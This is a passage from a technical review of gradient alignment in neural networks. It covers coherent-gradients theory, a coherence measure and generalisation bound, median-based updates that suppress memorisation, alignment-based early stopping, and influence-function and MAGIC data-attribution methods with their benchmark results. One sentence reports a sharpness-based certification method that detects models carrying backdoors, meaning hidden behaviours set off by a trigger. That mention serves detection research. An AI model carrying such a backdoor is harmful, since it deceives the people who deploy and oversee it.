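The results may differ because the studies used different losses. When the loss covers a whole page, the model must predict nearly every word of the content, which would favour meaning. When it covers only the answer "B", all the error comes from that answer, and the content affects the gradient only through the activations and the model's prediction, which would favour format. This is a conjecture, because neither group computed both losses on the same texts. The paraphrase experiment fits it, since accuracy collapsed when the answer changed and the prompt kept its meaning. But Giordani's two sets had identical answers and still separated, so the predicted text cannot be the only influence.

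Kim and colleagues tested whether model size or stage of training explained their result. The order was the same in every model and checkpoint, so neither accounts for it up to 13 billion parameters. The share of the gradient due to meaning may still grow with scale, as Kazdan and colleagues found, but remain too small to align the gradients of different questions from the same benchmark. The paraphrase test and the sentence pairs each used one model, and the insecure-code comparison used two versions of a model of one size, so they cannot show whether their results depend on scale.

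A component common to all gradients would raise every raw cosine, but it does not appear to explain the conflict. In the format study, datasets that shared neither task nor format class had an average cosine of almost exactly zero, so centring would remove little. In the translation study, the comparison with unrelated pages has much the same effect as centring. This is an inference from the published design and figures, and neither paper reports its results both with and without centring.

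**Translation and format.** Translating a page changes its words but leaves the task of continuing it much the same. Changing a question from True/False to multiple choice changes the task, because judging one statement is a different operation from choosing among four. The format study partly tests this distinction. Datasets that differed only in whether the options were labeled A–D or 1–4 still aligned, but alignment disappeared when the kind of answer changed. "Format" in this study may therefore refer more to the operation that produces the answer than to the look of the text, although JSON was the only format that asked the model to write an answer out.

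**Shared content and shared ability.** A page and its translation have the same content, whereas two arithmetic problems share only an ability. The two results could both be true if gradients reflect the content of a particular text but little that is common to a whole subject, though this is also a conjecture. Kim and colleagues point out a similar mismatch between their results and research that finds abstract connections between a model's output and its pretraining documents, but that research does not compare fine-tuning examples with one another.

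One experiment could decide among most of these explanations. It would translate the questions from the format study, keep each in several formats, and compare each question with its own variants under both losses and in the same models. If the translation of a multiple-choice question had a gradient close to the original's, while its True/False version did not, the kind of answer would matter more than the wording. If both were close, the near-zero cosines for shared tasks would result from averaging over different questions.

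## Gradient alignment and generalisation

In 2017, Chiyuan Zhang and others found that standard networks could memorise training images with random labels. Networks with the same architecture and training procedure did well on new images when trained on correct labels, so the difference must come from the data. One explanation is that per-sample gradients partly agree when the labels are correct but not when they are random.

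Chatterjee (2020) proposed this explanation in *Coherent Gradients*, and Chatterjee and Zielinski later added a measure of agreement, a theorem and larger experiments. They wanted to explain the generalisation gap, the difference between a model's loss on its training data and on new data. A model that does equally badly on both has no gap, so a small gap does not imply good predictions.

### The argument step by step

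Chatterjee starts from the premise that similar examples have similar gradients and dissimilar examples have dissimilar ones. Measurements on images and text support this only in part, because the label or the kind of answer can affect gradient similarity more than the content does. Chatterjee accepts that similarity between examples depends on the network's current parameters, which makes the premise difficult to test directly. In a later version of the argument, Chatterjee and Zielinski leave out the inputs and ask only whether the gradients of different examples align during training.

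Suppose two examples can each lower their loss in two independent and equally good ways, one of which is the same for both. Adding their gradients makes the component along the shared direction twice as large as the component along each private direction. Gradient descent changes parameters in proportion to the gradient, so it moves twice as far in the direction that helps both examples as in either direction that helps only one. The effect grows with the number of examples. The average of 100 gradients of length 1 still has length 1 if they all point the same way, but only about 0.1 if they are unrelated.

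*Edge of Stability Selectively Shapes Learning Across the Data Distribution* (2026) studies the "edge of stability", a stage of training in which the loss curves about as sharply as the step size allows. A group of unusual examples gained an advantage at this stage when they all lay away from the rest of the data in the same direction, but not when they lay equally far away in random directions. Distance alone therefore cannot explain the advantage, which the paper attributes to gradients that add up along a shared direction.

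Steps along shared directions also depend little on any one example. If 1,000 examples support a direction, training still moves along it when one of them is removed, but it no longer moves along a direction that only the removed example supported.

The final step links this independence to generalisation through algorithmic stability. Training is stable if replacing one training example barely changes the model's loss on that example. Averaged over possible training sets, this change in loss equals the generalisation gap, because the example is training data for the original model and unseen data for the retrained one. This step is a theorem, so any weakness in the argument is in the earlier steps.

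### An example with six features

Chatterjee and Zielinski illustrate the argument with a linear model, y = w·x, whose six weights start at zero. They train it on four examples with the loss ½(y − w·x)² and hold out a fifth. Every label is 1 or −1. In the "real" dataset, each example has one feature of its own and a sixth feature that all examples share. Both features equal the label, and the rest are zero. The "random" dataset is the same except that the sixth feature is always zero.

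By symmetry, the four training errors always have the same size, r. In the real data, the step that would reduce the loss on the first example is r × (1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 1), and on the second r × (0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1). The average over all four is

r × (¼, ¼, ¼, ¼, 0, 1).

The weight on the shared feature therefore grows four times as fast as the others, and training ends with the values below.

| | "Real" data | "Random" data |
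|---|---|---|
| Weight on each training example's own feature | 0.2 | 1 |
| Weight on the shared feature | 0.8 | 0 |
| Prediction for the held-out example (label −1) | −0.8 | 0 |
| Loss on the held-out example | 0.02 | 0.5 |
| Loss on a training example if training leaves it out | 0.03 | 0.5 |

The weights (1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0) fit both datasets perfectly, so gradient descent could have memorised the real data too. It reached different weights because the gradients shared a component. The last row shows that training on the real data is more stable. When one example is left out, the model trained on real data still predicts its label fairly well, while the prediction of the model trained on random data gives no information about the label.

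### Coherence as a number

To compare real networks, Chatterjee and Zielinski define the coherence of a set of gradients as

α = E[g·g′] / E[g·g],

where E is an average over examples, and g and g′ are the gradients of two examples drawn independently, so a pair can consist of the same example twice. The numerator is proportional to how much the average loss falls in one small step. The denominator is proportional to how much it would fall if every example could take its own step down its own gradient. α is 1 when all gradients are identical and 0 when they average to zero.

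In the real dataset, every gradient has squared length 2r², and two different gradients have a dot product of r². Of the 16 ordered pairs of training examples, 4 pair an example with itself and 12 do not, so

α = [(4 × 2 + 12 × 1)/16] / 2 = 1.25/2 = 5/8.

In the random dataset the gradients are orthogonal, and the same calculation gives [(4 × 1)/16]/1 = 1/4. Chatterjee and Zielinski interpret mα as the number of examples, including itself, that an average example helps. For m orthogonal gradients, α is always 1/m, so mα is 1 and each example helps only itself. For the real data, mα is 4 × 5/8 = 2.5. Each example helps itself fully and the three others half as much, because half of each gradient's squared length lies in the shared feature.

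Computing α takes only one pass over the data with two running sums, because its numerator equals the squared length of the average gradient. Comparing 50,000 gradients pair by pair would take about 1.25 billion dot products.

The same identity shows that α is the share of the gradients' average squared length that comes from their mean, which centring removes. Two groups of examples could therefore have the same α but very different centred cosines.

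### A bound on the generalisation gap

The theorem limits the expected generalisation gap after T steps of gradient descent on m examples:

|gap| ≤ (L²/m) × Σ_t η_t √(2(1 − α_t)) × Π_{k>t} (1 + η_k β).

Here η_t is the learning rate at step t, α_t is the coherence just before that step, L is the maximum length of any example's gradient, and β limits how fast a gradient can change as the parameters move. The bound on the gap is smaller with more examples, fewer steps or higher coherence.

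The proof compares two copies of a network that start from the same parameters and train on datasets that differ in one example. That example adds to the separation between the copies only when a batch contains it, by an amount proportional to the difference between the gradients of the original example and its replacement. On average, this difference is at most √(2(1 − α)) times the typical gradient length. Each later step can multiply the existing separation by 1 + ηβ, which gives the product in the bound. If ηβ is 0.01, a separation that arises 1,000 steps before the end can grow by a factor of about 21,000, so coherence matters more early in training than later. The batch size cancels out because a larger batch contains the example more often but gives it less weight, so the result also covers full-batch gradient descent.

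Earlier stability bounds, such as that of Hardt et al. (2016), assume that training is too short for any one example to have much influence. They cannot explain why networks trained long enough to memorise noise still generalise on real data. A bound that contains α can at least differ between real data and noise.

In practice, coherence (α) barely changes Chatterjee and Zielinski's generalisation bound. They call the bound "extremely loose" and consider it useful only qualitatively, partly because L and β are worst-case values and partly because α has a strong effect only when it is close to 1. In their main experiment, mα was about 20 for a sample of 50,000 real images, so α was about 0.0004. This lowers the square root in the bound by about 0.02% compared with orthogonal gradients, whereas halving it would take an α of 0.75. They suspect that measuring coherence layer by layer would give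 a tighter bound. The evidence that coherence explains the difference between real and random data is therefore experimental.

### Real images and noise images

Chatterjee and Zielinski trained ResNet-50, a large convolutional network, on ImageNet and on a copy that replaced every image with random noise. They used plain stochastic gradient descent with a constant learning rate and no explicit regularisation. Both networks reached nearly perfect training accuracy, but only the one trained on real images did better than chance on the test set.

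For a sample of 50,000 real training images, mα started near 1, rose to about 40 within the first few epochs and fell back to about 1 by the end. It stayed around 20 while the loss was falling. For noise images, mα rose and fell in the same way but usually stayed below 5, and each image's gradient helped the model fit only one or two images. Coherence was similar on test and training images.

These counts correspond to very weak alignment. If all gradients had the same length, an mα of 20 in a sample of 50,000 would mean an average cosine of 0.0004 between the gradients of two different images. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, so the sample contains about 50 images of each. The count would reach 20 if every same-class pair of gradients had a cosine of 0.39 and all other pairs were orthogonal. The experiment therefore fits the finding that alignment depends mostly on class, and it does not show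 that unrelated images help one another. The count grows roughly in proportion to the sample, so 100,000 images would give about 40.

ResNet-50 contains batch normalisation, so its per-sample gradients do not exist. Chatterjee and Zielinski instead inferred α from batches, using the fact that batches of k independent examples have coherence

α_batch = kα / (1 + (k − 1)α).

In an AlexNet (an older convolutional network) without batch normalisation, the inferred and directly computed values were almost identical. For Zhang and colleagues' random batches of language-model instruction data, the formula gives an α of about 0.03, so each example in a sample of 50,000 would help about 1,600 examples. This is 80 times the count for ResNet-50, which is implausible as a difference in generalisation, so the count is meaningful only for comparing datasets on the same model and sample size.

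### High coherence on noise

When AlexNet trained on noise images, mα peaked at 40, as high as for ResNet-50 on real images. AlexNet's coherence on real images was still more than twice as high and peaked much earlier in training, but each example appeared to help 40 others even while the network was memorising noise.

Chatterjee and Zielinski reply that whole-network coherence is a weighted average over layers, so it can hide which layer is memorising. In the first convolutional layer, coherence (mα) was about 1 for noise images and much higher for real ones. In the fully connected layers near the output, it was similar for both. On this view, the first layer memorised the noise images one by one, and the later layers could then treat them all alike.

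Gradients can align strongly even when a network does not generalise. Chatterjee and Zielinski trained a small linear network with two hidden units on the random six-feature dataset, and it only memorised the four examples. In the first layer the gradients were orthogonal, and mα was 1. In the second layer mα was 4, the maximum for four examples.

The reply explains how whole-network coherence can mislead, but the first-layer measurement is weaker evidence than it looks. A layer's gradient is the product of its error signals and its inputs, and the inputs to the first layer are the pixels. Two images of independent noise are nearly orthogonal, so their first-layer gradients are too, whether or not memorisation happens in that layer. Real images with random labels would be a better test, because randomising the labels leaves the pixel similarities unchanged. The AlexNet result also makes the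 measure less useful in practice, since a user would need to know in advance which layer to examine.

### Removing weakly supported directions

Measurements like these can only show that coherence and generalisation occur together, but an intervention can test the mechanism. If gradient directions that few examples share cause memorisation, removing those directions from each update should reduce it.

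Winsorised gradient descent does this for each parameter separately. It collects the per-sample gradients for the parameter, replaces the c% largest and c% smallest values with the nearest remaining value, and then averages. Suppose that 5 of 100 examples have a gradient of 1 for some parameter and the rest have 0. The ordinary average is 0.05, but with c = 8 the five values become 0 and the parameter does not move. If 50 examples have a gradient of 1, the average stays at 0.5.

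Chatterjee and Zielinski tested this on a small network for handwritten digits, with batches of 100 and between 0% and 100% of the labels randomised. The gap between training and test accuracy shrank as c rose. At c = 8 the network could no longer fit the wrong labels, and its training accuracy stayed below the proportion of labels that were correct. Learning random labels slowed much more than learning real ones. With strong clipping, training sometimes became unstable and accuracy fell, and they could only guess why.

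The method needs every per-sample gradient, which rules it out for ImageNet. M3 is a version for larger networks that takes less computation. It computes the average gradients of three small batches and updates each parameter with the median of the three. An unusual example appears in only one batch, so if it pushes that batch's average far from the others, the median excludes that average. The comparison run used the mean of the three averages, which amounts to ordinary training.

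The table gives the gap between training and test accuracy for ResNet-50, in percentage points. The last column gives the implied test accuracy, which is training accuracy minus the gap. Ordinary training reached 100% training accuracy. M3's training accuracy was close to 100% on real images and stayed below 50% when half the images were noise.

| Training images | Update | Gap | Implied test accuracy |
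|---|---|---|---|
| All real | Mean | 47.15 | about 53% |
| All real | Median (M3) | 43.34 | below 57% |
| Half noise | Mean | 77.13 | about 23% |
| Half noise | Median (M3) | 25.90 | below 24% |

When half the images were replaced by noise, M3 learned the real images but not the noise, as the theory predicts. When all the images were noise, M3 learned nothing, while ordinary training memorised the whole set. This comparison is the best evidence that memorisation depends on weakly supported gradient directions, because the runs differed only in how they combined the three gradients.

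These results are weaker evidence that suppressing these directions improves predictions. In the half-noise run, the gap between training and test accuracy fell by 51 points, but test accuracy can have risen by little more than one point. Nearly all of the reduction came from the network not fitting the noise. On real images, test accuracy rose by at most about four points.

Suppression could also do harm where rare examples matter. A median over individual examples discards any pattern that fewer than half of them support, whether it comes from a labelling error or from a real but uncommon kind of image. Averaging within batches reduces this effect. Hölzl and colleagues cite research showing that rare images have an outsized influence on models trained on natural photographs, which suggests that some weakly supported directions are worth keeping. The ImageNet runs did not test this separately.

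M3 also needs a careful choice of batch size and learning rate. If the three batches are very large, their average gradients barely differ and the median removes little, but very small batches make batch normalisation unreliable. Some learning rates made training unstable.

### Mislabelled and difficult examples

Coherence may also explain why networks learn correct labels before wrong ones. Correctly labelled examples share patterns, so their gradients add up, while the gradients of wrongly labelled examples point in different directions. Chatterjee tested this on 60,000 handwritten digits, using a network with one hidden layer of 2,048 units. He randomised 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100% of the labels. The network reached 100% training accuracy in every case, but it learned more slowly as the noise increased, and it fitted the correct labels before the wrong ones.

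He also recorded the gradients directly for a sample of 400 examples and 600 weights. With 25% or 50% of the labels randomised, the correctly labelled examples contributed most of the early fall in the loss, and the mislabelled ones contributed more once the network had fitted the correctly labelled ones. This crossover disappeared when he shuffled which examples counted as mislabelled. He describes the result for the first ten steps, where the difference per example was greatest, as only somewhat significant.

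Chatterjee and Zielinski repeated the comparison on ImageNet with half the labels randomised, and found higher coherence and faster learning for the correctly labelled images. This gives a reason for early stopping, which ends training before the network has fitted everything, because the network first learns in directions that many examples support and later mostly fits individual errors. Chatterjee and Zielinski suggest that test accuracy can drop as a network fits wrong labels because some of those labels may agree with one another by chance.

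The same reasoning applies to correct labels that are hard to learn. Researchers trained ResNet-50 eight times, each time to 50% training accuracy, and counted how often it misclassified each of the 1.28 million training images. It classified about 252,000 images correctly every time and 249,000 incorrectly every time. They then built one dataset from the easier images and another from the harder ones, each with 500,000 training images and 50,000 test images. The easy dataset had higher coherence and a smaller generalisation gap. A network trained on easy images correctly classified 71% of new easy images, while one trained on hard images correctly classified 17% of new hard images.

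Easy images are easy because of what they share with other images, not because of individual properties such as larger gradients, at least for AlexNet at a very low learning rate. Chatterjee and Zielinski tested this by training the network on one image at a time, using 500 of the easiest images and 500 of the hardest. Fitting an easy image took 43.12 steps on average and fitting a hard one took 40.76, a difference that was not statistically significant.

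The two datasets differ in more than coherence. Images that a network gets wrong in all eight runs probably include many that are mislabelled or ambiguous. These would have unaligned gradients and a larger generalisation gap, because a network cannot predict wrong labels on new images. Choosing images by how early the network learns them therefore cannot show whether low coherence causes poor generalisation or is a sign of bad labels.

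### Cause or by-product

In most of these networks, coherence rises and then falls, although in rare cases, such as a fully connected network on handwritten digits, it starts high. Coherence rises and falls on noise as well as on real data, so Chatterjee and Zielinski conclude that this pattern is an effect of optimisation, not generalisation.

Coherence can change while the data stay the same, as in the one-weight model y = wx trained with squared loss on the examples (x, y) = (2, 3) and (1, 9). At w = −4 the gradients are −22 and −13, and α is 0.94. At w = −1 both gradients are −10, and α is 1. At w = 3, which minimises the average loss, the gradients are 6 and −6, and α is 0. A single gradient descent run that starts at w = −4 passes through all three weights.

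Coherence also falls because the gradients of examples the network has fitted become zero. If only a fraction p of the examples have nonzero gradients, α is p times its value for those examples. Fitting 90% of the examples therefore cuts α to a tenth, even if the remaining gradients are as well aligned as before. Late in training, mα was about 1 for ResNet-50 on both real and noise images, so measuring it at that point cannot distinguish the network that generalises from the one that does not. The theory concerns the whole path of training, so it does not require coherence to last, but using α as a predictor requires measuring it throughout the run.

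Gradient length could also explain the difference between real and noise images, since α gives long gradients more weight. Chatterjee and Zielinski therefore ran a version of the experiment in which every batch gradient had length 1, both for training and for measuring coherence. This version compared real and random labels on the same images, instead of real and noise images, and coherence was still much higher with real labels.

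The rise is harder to interpret, because learning can increase coherence. They show this by adding a layer to the six-feature model, so that the weight on feature j becomes the product u_j w_j, with u_j and w_j both starting at 0.01. The gradient for each of u_j and w_j is proportional to the other, so growth is now exponential. Its rate is four times as high for the shared feature as for an individual feature. By the time the shared feature's u_j and w_j have grown 100-fold, to about 1, those of an individual feature have grown by a factor of only 100^(1/4), or 3.2, and their product is 0.001.

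The held-out loss is then less than a millionth, compared with 0.02 for the single-layer model. Coherence rises from 2.5 to nearly 4 because the shared feature comes to dominate every gradient. In this example, the initial alignment determines which feature the network learns, and learning that feature increases the alignment. High coherence in a trained network could therefore be a cause of good generalisation, a result of it, or both.

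Starting weights can override coherence. In the small network with two hidden units, only one, the useful unit, receives the shared feature. With equal starting weights, the network relies on the useful unit and generalises well. If the other unit's outgoing weight starts at 0.1 or 0.2 instead of 0.01, the useful unit still overtakes it. Above some larger starting value, the useful unit cannot overtake it, and the network memorises the same data. The outgoing weights of both units had perfect coherence throughout, so coherence at that layer could not be used to predict the outcome.

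*Extreme Memorization via Scale of Initialization* (2020) studies a similar effect in ordinary image classifiers, where larger starting weights lead to more memorisation. Its measure resembles α, but it compares only images of the same class and then averages over classes. According to Chatterjee and Zielinski, this measure correlates well with generalisation on small datasets such as CIFAR-10 as the scale of the starting weights changes. They object that it does not extend to problems without classes, such as predicting a number or generating text.

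### Alignment as a warning signal

Measuring alignment during training could show when to stop, without holding back data for a validation set. Hölzl and colleagues take the cosine between each training image's negative gradient and the last layer's weights, and combine these cosines into a single number, gradient-weight alignment (GWA). GWA is the average cosine divided by the cosines' excess kurtosis plus 1.2. Excess kurtosis is high when a few extreme values account for much of the spread, so GWA falls when a small number of images have cosines very different from the rest. Training stops where GWA peaks, ignoring the first 10% of steps.

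The table shows test accuracy, averaged over three runs, for a vision transformer and for ConvNeXt, a convolutional network. The validation columns give results when 10% or 1% of the images are held back to choose when to stop training. The last column gives results for Gradient Disparity, an older method that stops training when the gradients of different batches move apart.

| Network and data | 10% held back | 1% held back | GWA | Gradient Disparity |
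|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 | 81.10 | 79.99 | 81.57 | 79.22 |
| Transformer, CIFAR-10 with 17% wrong labels | 75.23 | 74.75 | 75.70 | 74.66 |
| Transformer, ImageNet | 73.01 | 73.46 | 73.28 | 67.22 |
| ConvNeXt, CIFAR-10 | 89.86 | 90.62 | 89.73 | 89.25 |
| ConvNeXt, CIFAR-10 with 17% wrong labels | 82.30 | 83.01 | 82.55 | 81.71 |
| ConvNeXt, ImageNet | 71.24 | 71.60 | 71.25 | 71.23 |

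GWA did about as well as a validation set, which is useful where labelled data are scarce. Its advantage over the 10% split was at most half a point, often less than the spread between runs, and some of it may come from training on the images that the split holds back. The 1% split did better than GWA in four of the six settings. For ConvNeXt on ImageNet, Gradient Disparity never triggered early stopping, so its 71.23% is the result of training to the end, which early stopping barely improved.

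Gradient Disparity, which compares gradients directly, did worst. It either stopped training much too early or, in most experiments, did not stop it at all. It is only one way of turning gradient agreement into a stopping rule, but it is closer to the coherent-gradients argument than GWA is, because GWA never compares two examples.

GWA also correlated strongly with final test accuracy across networks trained on data with different proportions of wrong labels. This is an easy test for GWA because wrong labels lower accuracy and also directly lower the agreement between an image's label and the network's scores, which the alignment reflects. Nearly all the images with negative alignment that Hölzl and colleagues show from the noisy dataset are mislabelled, so the measure may be as useful for finding bad labels as for predicting accuracy.

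Fine-tuning needed a different stopping rule because alignment started high, dipped, and then rose again. Hölzl and colleagues therefore looked for the peak after the dip. With this change, a pretrained transformer reached 84.15% on ImageNet, compared with 84.04% when they used a 10% validation set to choose the stopping point.

Low coherence may also reveal problems in a finished model. Models are commonly found to generalise better when small changes to their parameters barely raise the loss. In *Certification of Machine Learning Models via Directional Sharpness*, Tan, Gascón and colleagues (2026) argue that testing for this can miss a model whose loss looks flat on average but is sharp for some groups of examples. Their method applies a series of small parameter changes, each based on a different small batch, and measures the sharpness of the loss after each one.

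They report that this measure predicts generalisation better than existing sharpness measures. It also detects overfitted models and models with backdoors (hidden behaviours set off by a particular trigger), even when test accuracy and ordinary sharpness look normal. Their theoretical analysis covers departures from normal training that lower gradient coherence.

Chatterjee and Zielinski argued that generalisation depends more on the relationship between examples than on flatness. They expect better generalisation when each example's loss has a sharp minimum but all the minima coincide than when the minima are shallow but in different places.

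### Models that predict the next state of a fluid

Chatterjee and Zielinski tested only image classifiers and list language as an open question. In *Generalization vs. Memorization in Autoregressive Deep Learning*, Amarel, Hengartner and colleagues (2026) studied a different kind of sequence model, which predicts the next state of a fluid flow from its current state. The same equations govern every flow at every moment. They argue that if a network had learned those equations, training on one moment should improve its predictions at all the others.

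One study trained a convolutional network with about 13 million parameters and a transformer with about 5 million on simulated flows from three families of starting conditions. On held-out flows, the influence of one example's gradient on another's prediction fell quickly as the time between the examples increased, and there was almost none between families. Influence also decayed with the distance between the input states, as stiffness does in image classifiers. The study concludes that the networks interpolate between nearby states and have not learned a general law, even though their single-step error was low.

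The study's measure weights the overlap between two gradients by the inverse of the tangent-kernel metric, which discounts directions that many examples share. Because this differs from the plain gradient cosine, the result is harder to compare with the others. A batch has about 3 million output values, fewer than the number of parameters in either network. Because of this, the measure without regularisation would give zero influence between any two examples whose output gradients were linearly independent, even if their cosine was 0.9. Regularisation softens this effect, but part of the missing influence between flows could still come from the weighting. Raw cosines between the same pairs, with a baseline from an untrained network, would show how much.

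## Estimating which training examples influenced a prediction

Data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a model's behaviour, such as its answer to a particular question. This contribution is usually defined counterfactually, as how much the answer would change if the model were retrained without the example. Retraining for each of millions of examples would take too much computation, so attribution methods estimate the change from gradients. They compare the gradient of a training example, z, with the gradient of a query, q, the test example whose loss one wants to explain.

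### One dot product with different weights

Most of these methods fit the form

score(z, q) = g(q)ᵀ M g(z),

where M is a matrix of weights. If M leaves the gradients unchanged, the score is the plain dot product, which estimates how much one small training step on z lowers the loss on q. A positive score means that z helped, so removing it should raise the loss on q.

TracIn, the method of Pruthi and colleagues, adds up this effect over training. Ideally the sum would cover every step that used z, with the parameters as they stood at that step. In practice it covers a few saved checkpoints,

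score(z, q) = Σ_c η_c g_c(q)·g_c(z),

where η_c is the learning rate at checkpoint c. The sum counts the immediate effect of each step and ignores how that step alters the ones after it.

Influence functions come from robust statistics, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. They start from the end of training. The derivation in Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, assumes that the parameters minimise the average loss over N examples, so that the N gradients average to zero. Taking out z removes g(z)/N from that average, and the parameters must move until the gradients balance again. If they move by a small amount Δ, the average gradient changes by about HΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Balance therefore requires HΔ = g(z)/N, so Δ = H⁻¹g(z)/N, and the loss on the query changes by

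g(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z) / N.

The formula now weights gradient similarity by the inverse of the loss's curvature. Suppose a model estimates the average of the labels 0, 0, 0 and 4 by minimizing the mean of the loss ½(w − y)². The best w is 1 and the curvature is 1. The last example's gradient is −3, so the formula predicts that removing it will lower w by 3/4, but the true change is 1. With N examples, the estimate for this loss is always (N − 1)/N of the true change, so it is only 0.1% too small with 1,000 examples.

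### How curvature changes the ranking

Suppose a model has two parameters and the query's gradient is (1, 1). Two training examples have gradients (1, 0) and (0, 0.5). The average loss has a curvature of 10 along the first parameter and 0.1 along the second, so the inverse-curvature weights are 0.1 and 10.

| Score | Candidate (1, 0) | Candidate (0, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product | 1 | 0.5 |
| Cosine | 0.71 | 0.71 |
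| Dot product with weights (0.1, 10) | 0.1 | 5 |
| Cosine with the same weights | 0.10 | 0.995 |

The first candidate has the larger dot product, the two have equal cosine similarity, and the second scores 50 times higher once the gradients are weighted by inverse curvature. The loss curves steeply along the first parameter, so the remaining examples keep that parameter close to its current value when one example is removed. They constrain the second parameter only weakly, so it moves 100 times as far for a gradient of the same size.

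The ranking therefore depends most on the flattest directions, which are the hardest to measure. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, point out that the formula requires a true minimum of the loss, with positive curvature in every direction. Neural networks rarely reach a minimum in training, and they usually have some directions with zero or negative curvature. The standard fix, damping, adds a constant λ to every curvature. In the example, λ = 1 cuts the second candidate's lead from 50 times to 5 times, and above λ = 9.8 the first candidate is ahead again. Heavy damping thus brings back the plain dot product and no longer estimates the effect of removing an example.

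### Approximating the curvature

The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, so every practical method approximates it. Most approximations estimate the curvature from gradients. They give a small weight to directions in which many examples have large gradients, so two examples score highly when their gradients share an unusual direction. This weighting has part of the effect of centring the gradients, because it also shrinks the direction that all examples share.

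K-FAC uses the fact that a layer's gradient is an outer product of its error signal δ and its activations a. It treats the two as statistically independent, which leaves two small matrices to invert: A, the average outer product of the activations with themselves, and S, the same for the error signals. For a single token, the layer's contribution to the score is

(δ_qᵀ S⁻¹ δ_z)(a_qᵀ A⁻¹ a_z),

which is the familiar product of two similarities with weights inside each. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, A and S have two million entries between them, while the full curvature of the layer has 10¹². EK-FAC keeps the directions that K-FAC finds and measures the curvature along each one again. Both methods ignore curvature that links different layers, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) notes.

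TRAK, from 2023, instead compresses the output gradients by random projection and weights their dot products by an inverse matrix built from the compressed gradients. It also multiplies by the size of the error on each training example, which the output gradients leave out. It averages over several trained models to make the estimate more stable. TrackStar, a 2025 method for language models, also compresses the gradients, and it computes its weights from the compressed gradients of both training examples and queries.

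TrackStar scales each weighted gradient to length 1 so that badly predicted texts with long gradients do not dominate the scores. The score is then the weighted cosine in the last row of the table. Sindlinger and colleagues apply the same scaling to every gradient method they test.

### Following the whole training run

In *MAGIC*, Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) drop the assumption that training has finished at a minimum. They give every training example a weight, normally 1, and compute how a small change in that weight would affect the final loss on the query, tracing the effect through every step of training.

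For plain gradient descent the result is again a weighted dot product. A slightly larger weight on z at step t shifts the parameters along −g_t(z). Each later step k multiplies the shift by (I − ηH_k), where I is the identity matrix, because the gradient at the shifted parameters differs by H_k times the shift. Adding up all T steps gives

score(z, q) = Σ_t η g(q)ᵀ (I − ηH_{T−1}) ⋯ (I − ηH_{t+1}) g_t(z),

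leaving out the batch size. If one ignores the brackets and takes the query's gradient at each checkpoint, this becomes TracIn. If the gradients and the curvature never change and training goes on for ever, the sum converges to the influence function.

To show the effect of each simplification, the table gives the weight that each method puts on a single direction with fixed curvature after 100 steps with a learning rate of 0.1.

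| Curvature | TracIn, all steps | Influence function | Full run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 1.0 |
| 0.01 | 10 | 100 | 9.5 |

Real training runs have both steep and flat directions. The influence function is accurate in the steep ones, where training has had time to converge, and TracIn is nearly accurate in the flat ones, where it has not.

MAGIC computes the sum without forming any of the matrices. It goes backwards through the run, reloading the saved parameters and batch at each step and applying the chain rule, and it works for Adam as well as for plain gradient descent. It requires training to respond smoothly to small changes in the weights, which some standard training recipes do not. Ilyas and Engstrom found that running a few hundred ordinary steps first often fixes this, but the method then cannot attribute anything to the data used in those steps. SOURCE, a related method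 that needs less computation, divides the run into a few segments and treats the gradients and curvature as constant within each.

### Checking the estimates by retraining

Removing one example usually changes a model less than retraining it with a different random seed does, so a test on single examples mostly measures noise. The common test, the linear datamodeling score (LDS), removes groups instead. One trains a model on each of many random subsets of the training data, each leaving out, say, 1% of the examples, and records each model's loss on the query. The prediction for a subset is the sum of the influence scores of the omitted examples. The LDS is the rank correlation between predicted and actual results across the subsets, averaged over queries. It is 1 for a perfect ordering and about 0 for guessing.

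In *Bergson*, a paper on an attribution library, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) ran this test on GPT-2, a small language model, after fine-tuning it on Wikipedia text. They used 50 queries and 400 retrained models.

| Method | What it uses | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | The whole training run | 0.98 |
| SOURCE | A few segments of the run | 0.39 |
| EK-FAC | The final model, with approximate curvature | 0.26 |
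| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.18 |

Ilyas and Engstrom report much the same gap. With 1% of the data removed, MAGIC scored 0.96 on CIFAR-10, compared with about 0.25 for existing methods. On Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, it scored 0.97, while the others did no better than chance. In *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation*, Chen, Golubovic and colleagues (2026) later measured MAGIC's score on CIFAR-10 as 0.91 with 1% removed and 0.78 with 5% removed. On a language model they fine-tuned on children's stories, it scored above 0.99 in both cases. Scores can fall as more data is removed because the estimate is a linear approximation around the full dataset.

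The near-perfect figures hold when every retrained model starts from the same parameters and sees its batches in the same order, so only the data differ. MAGIC therefore estimates how one particular model would have changed if its training data had been different. The older methods estimate the average over many possible runs, so computing their LDS against a single run sets a harder target than they were designed for.

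The other limit is running time. Each query needs its own pass back through training, which takes three to five times as long as training the model. For a single query this is faster than TRAK or EK-FAC, but the running time grows with the number of queries, while theirs hardly changes. Chen and colleagues reduce it by running the backward pass on combinations of queries and reconstructing the individual scores. With 50 passes for 500 queries, the LDS at 1% removal was 0.34 on CIFAR-10 and 0.39 on the stories. With 100 passes it was 0.45 and 0.55.

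More accurate curvature gives better predictions for methods that use only the final model, at least at small scale. Hong and colleagues trained small networks on 1,617 images of handwritten digits, which let them compute the exact Hessian, and retrained about 5,000 times for each setting. The exact Hessian predicted the results of retraining best or nearly so, followed by the approximations in order of faithfulness, with K-FAC last. The size of an approximation error was a poor guide to how much it reduced prediction accuracy. After ten epochs, the common simplification of dropping the part of the curvature that comes from the network's own non-linearity accounted for 3.5% of the total curvature error but 72% of the lost accuracy. After 1,000 epochs, it accounted for only 5% of the lost accuracy, and ignoring the links between layers did the most damage.

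Another check removes the training examples that a method ranks highest. Because removing any data can hurt a model, *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) also removes the same number of examples at random as a control. Quirke and colleagues applied this check to MAGIC, using a 7-billion-parameter model that they had fine-tuned on biosecurity texts. Deleting the 10% of tokens with the highest scores raised the loss on a biosecurity test by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%.

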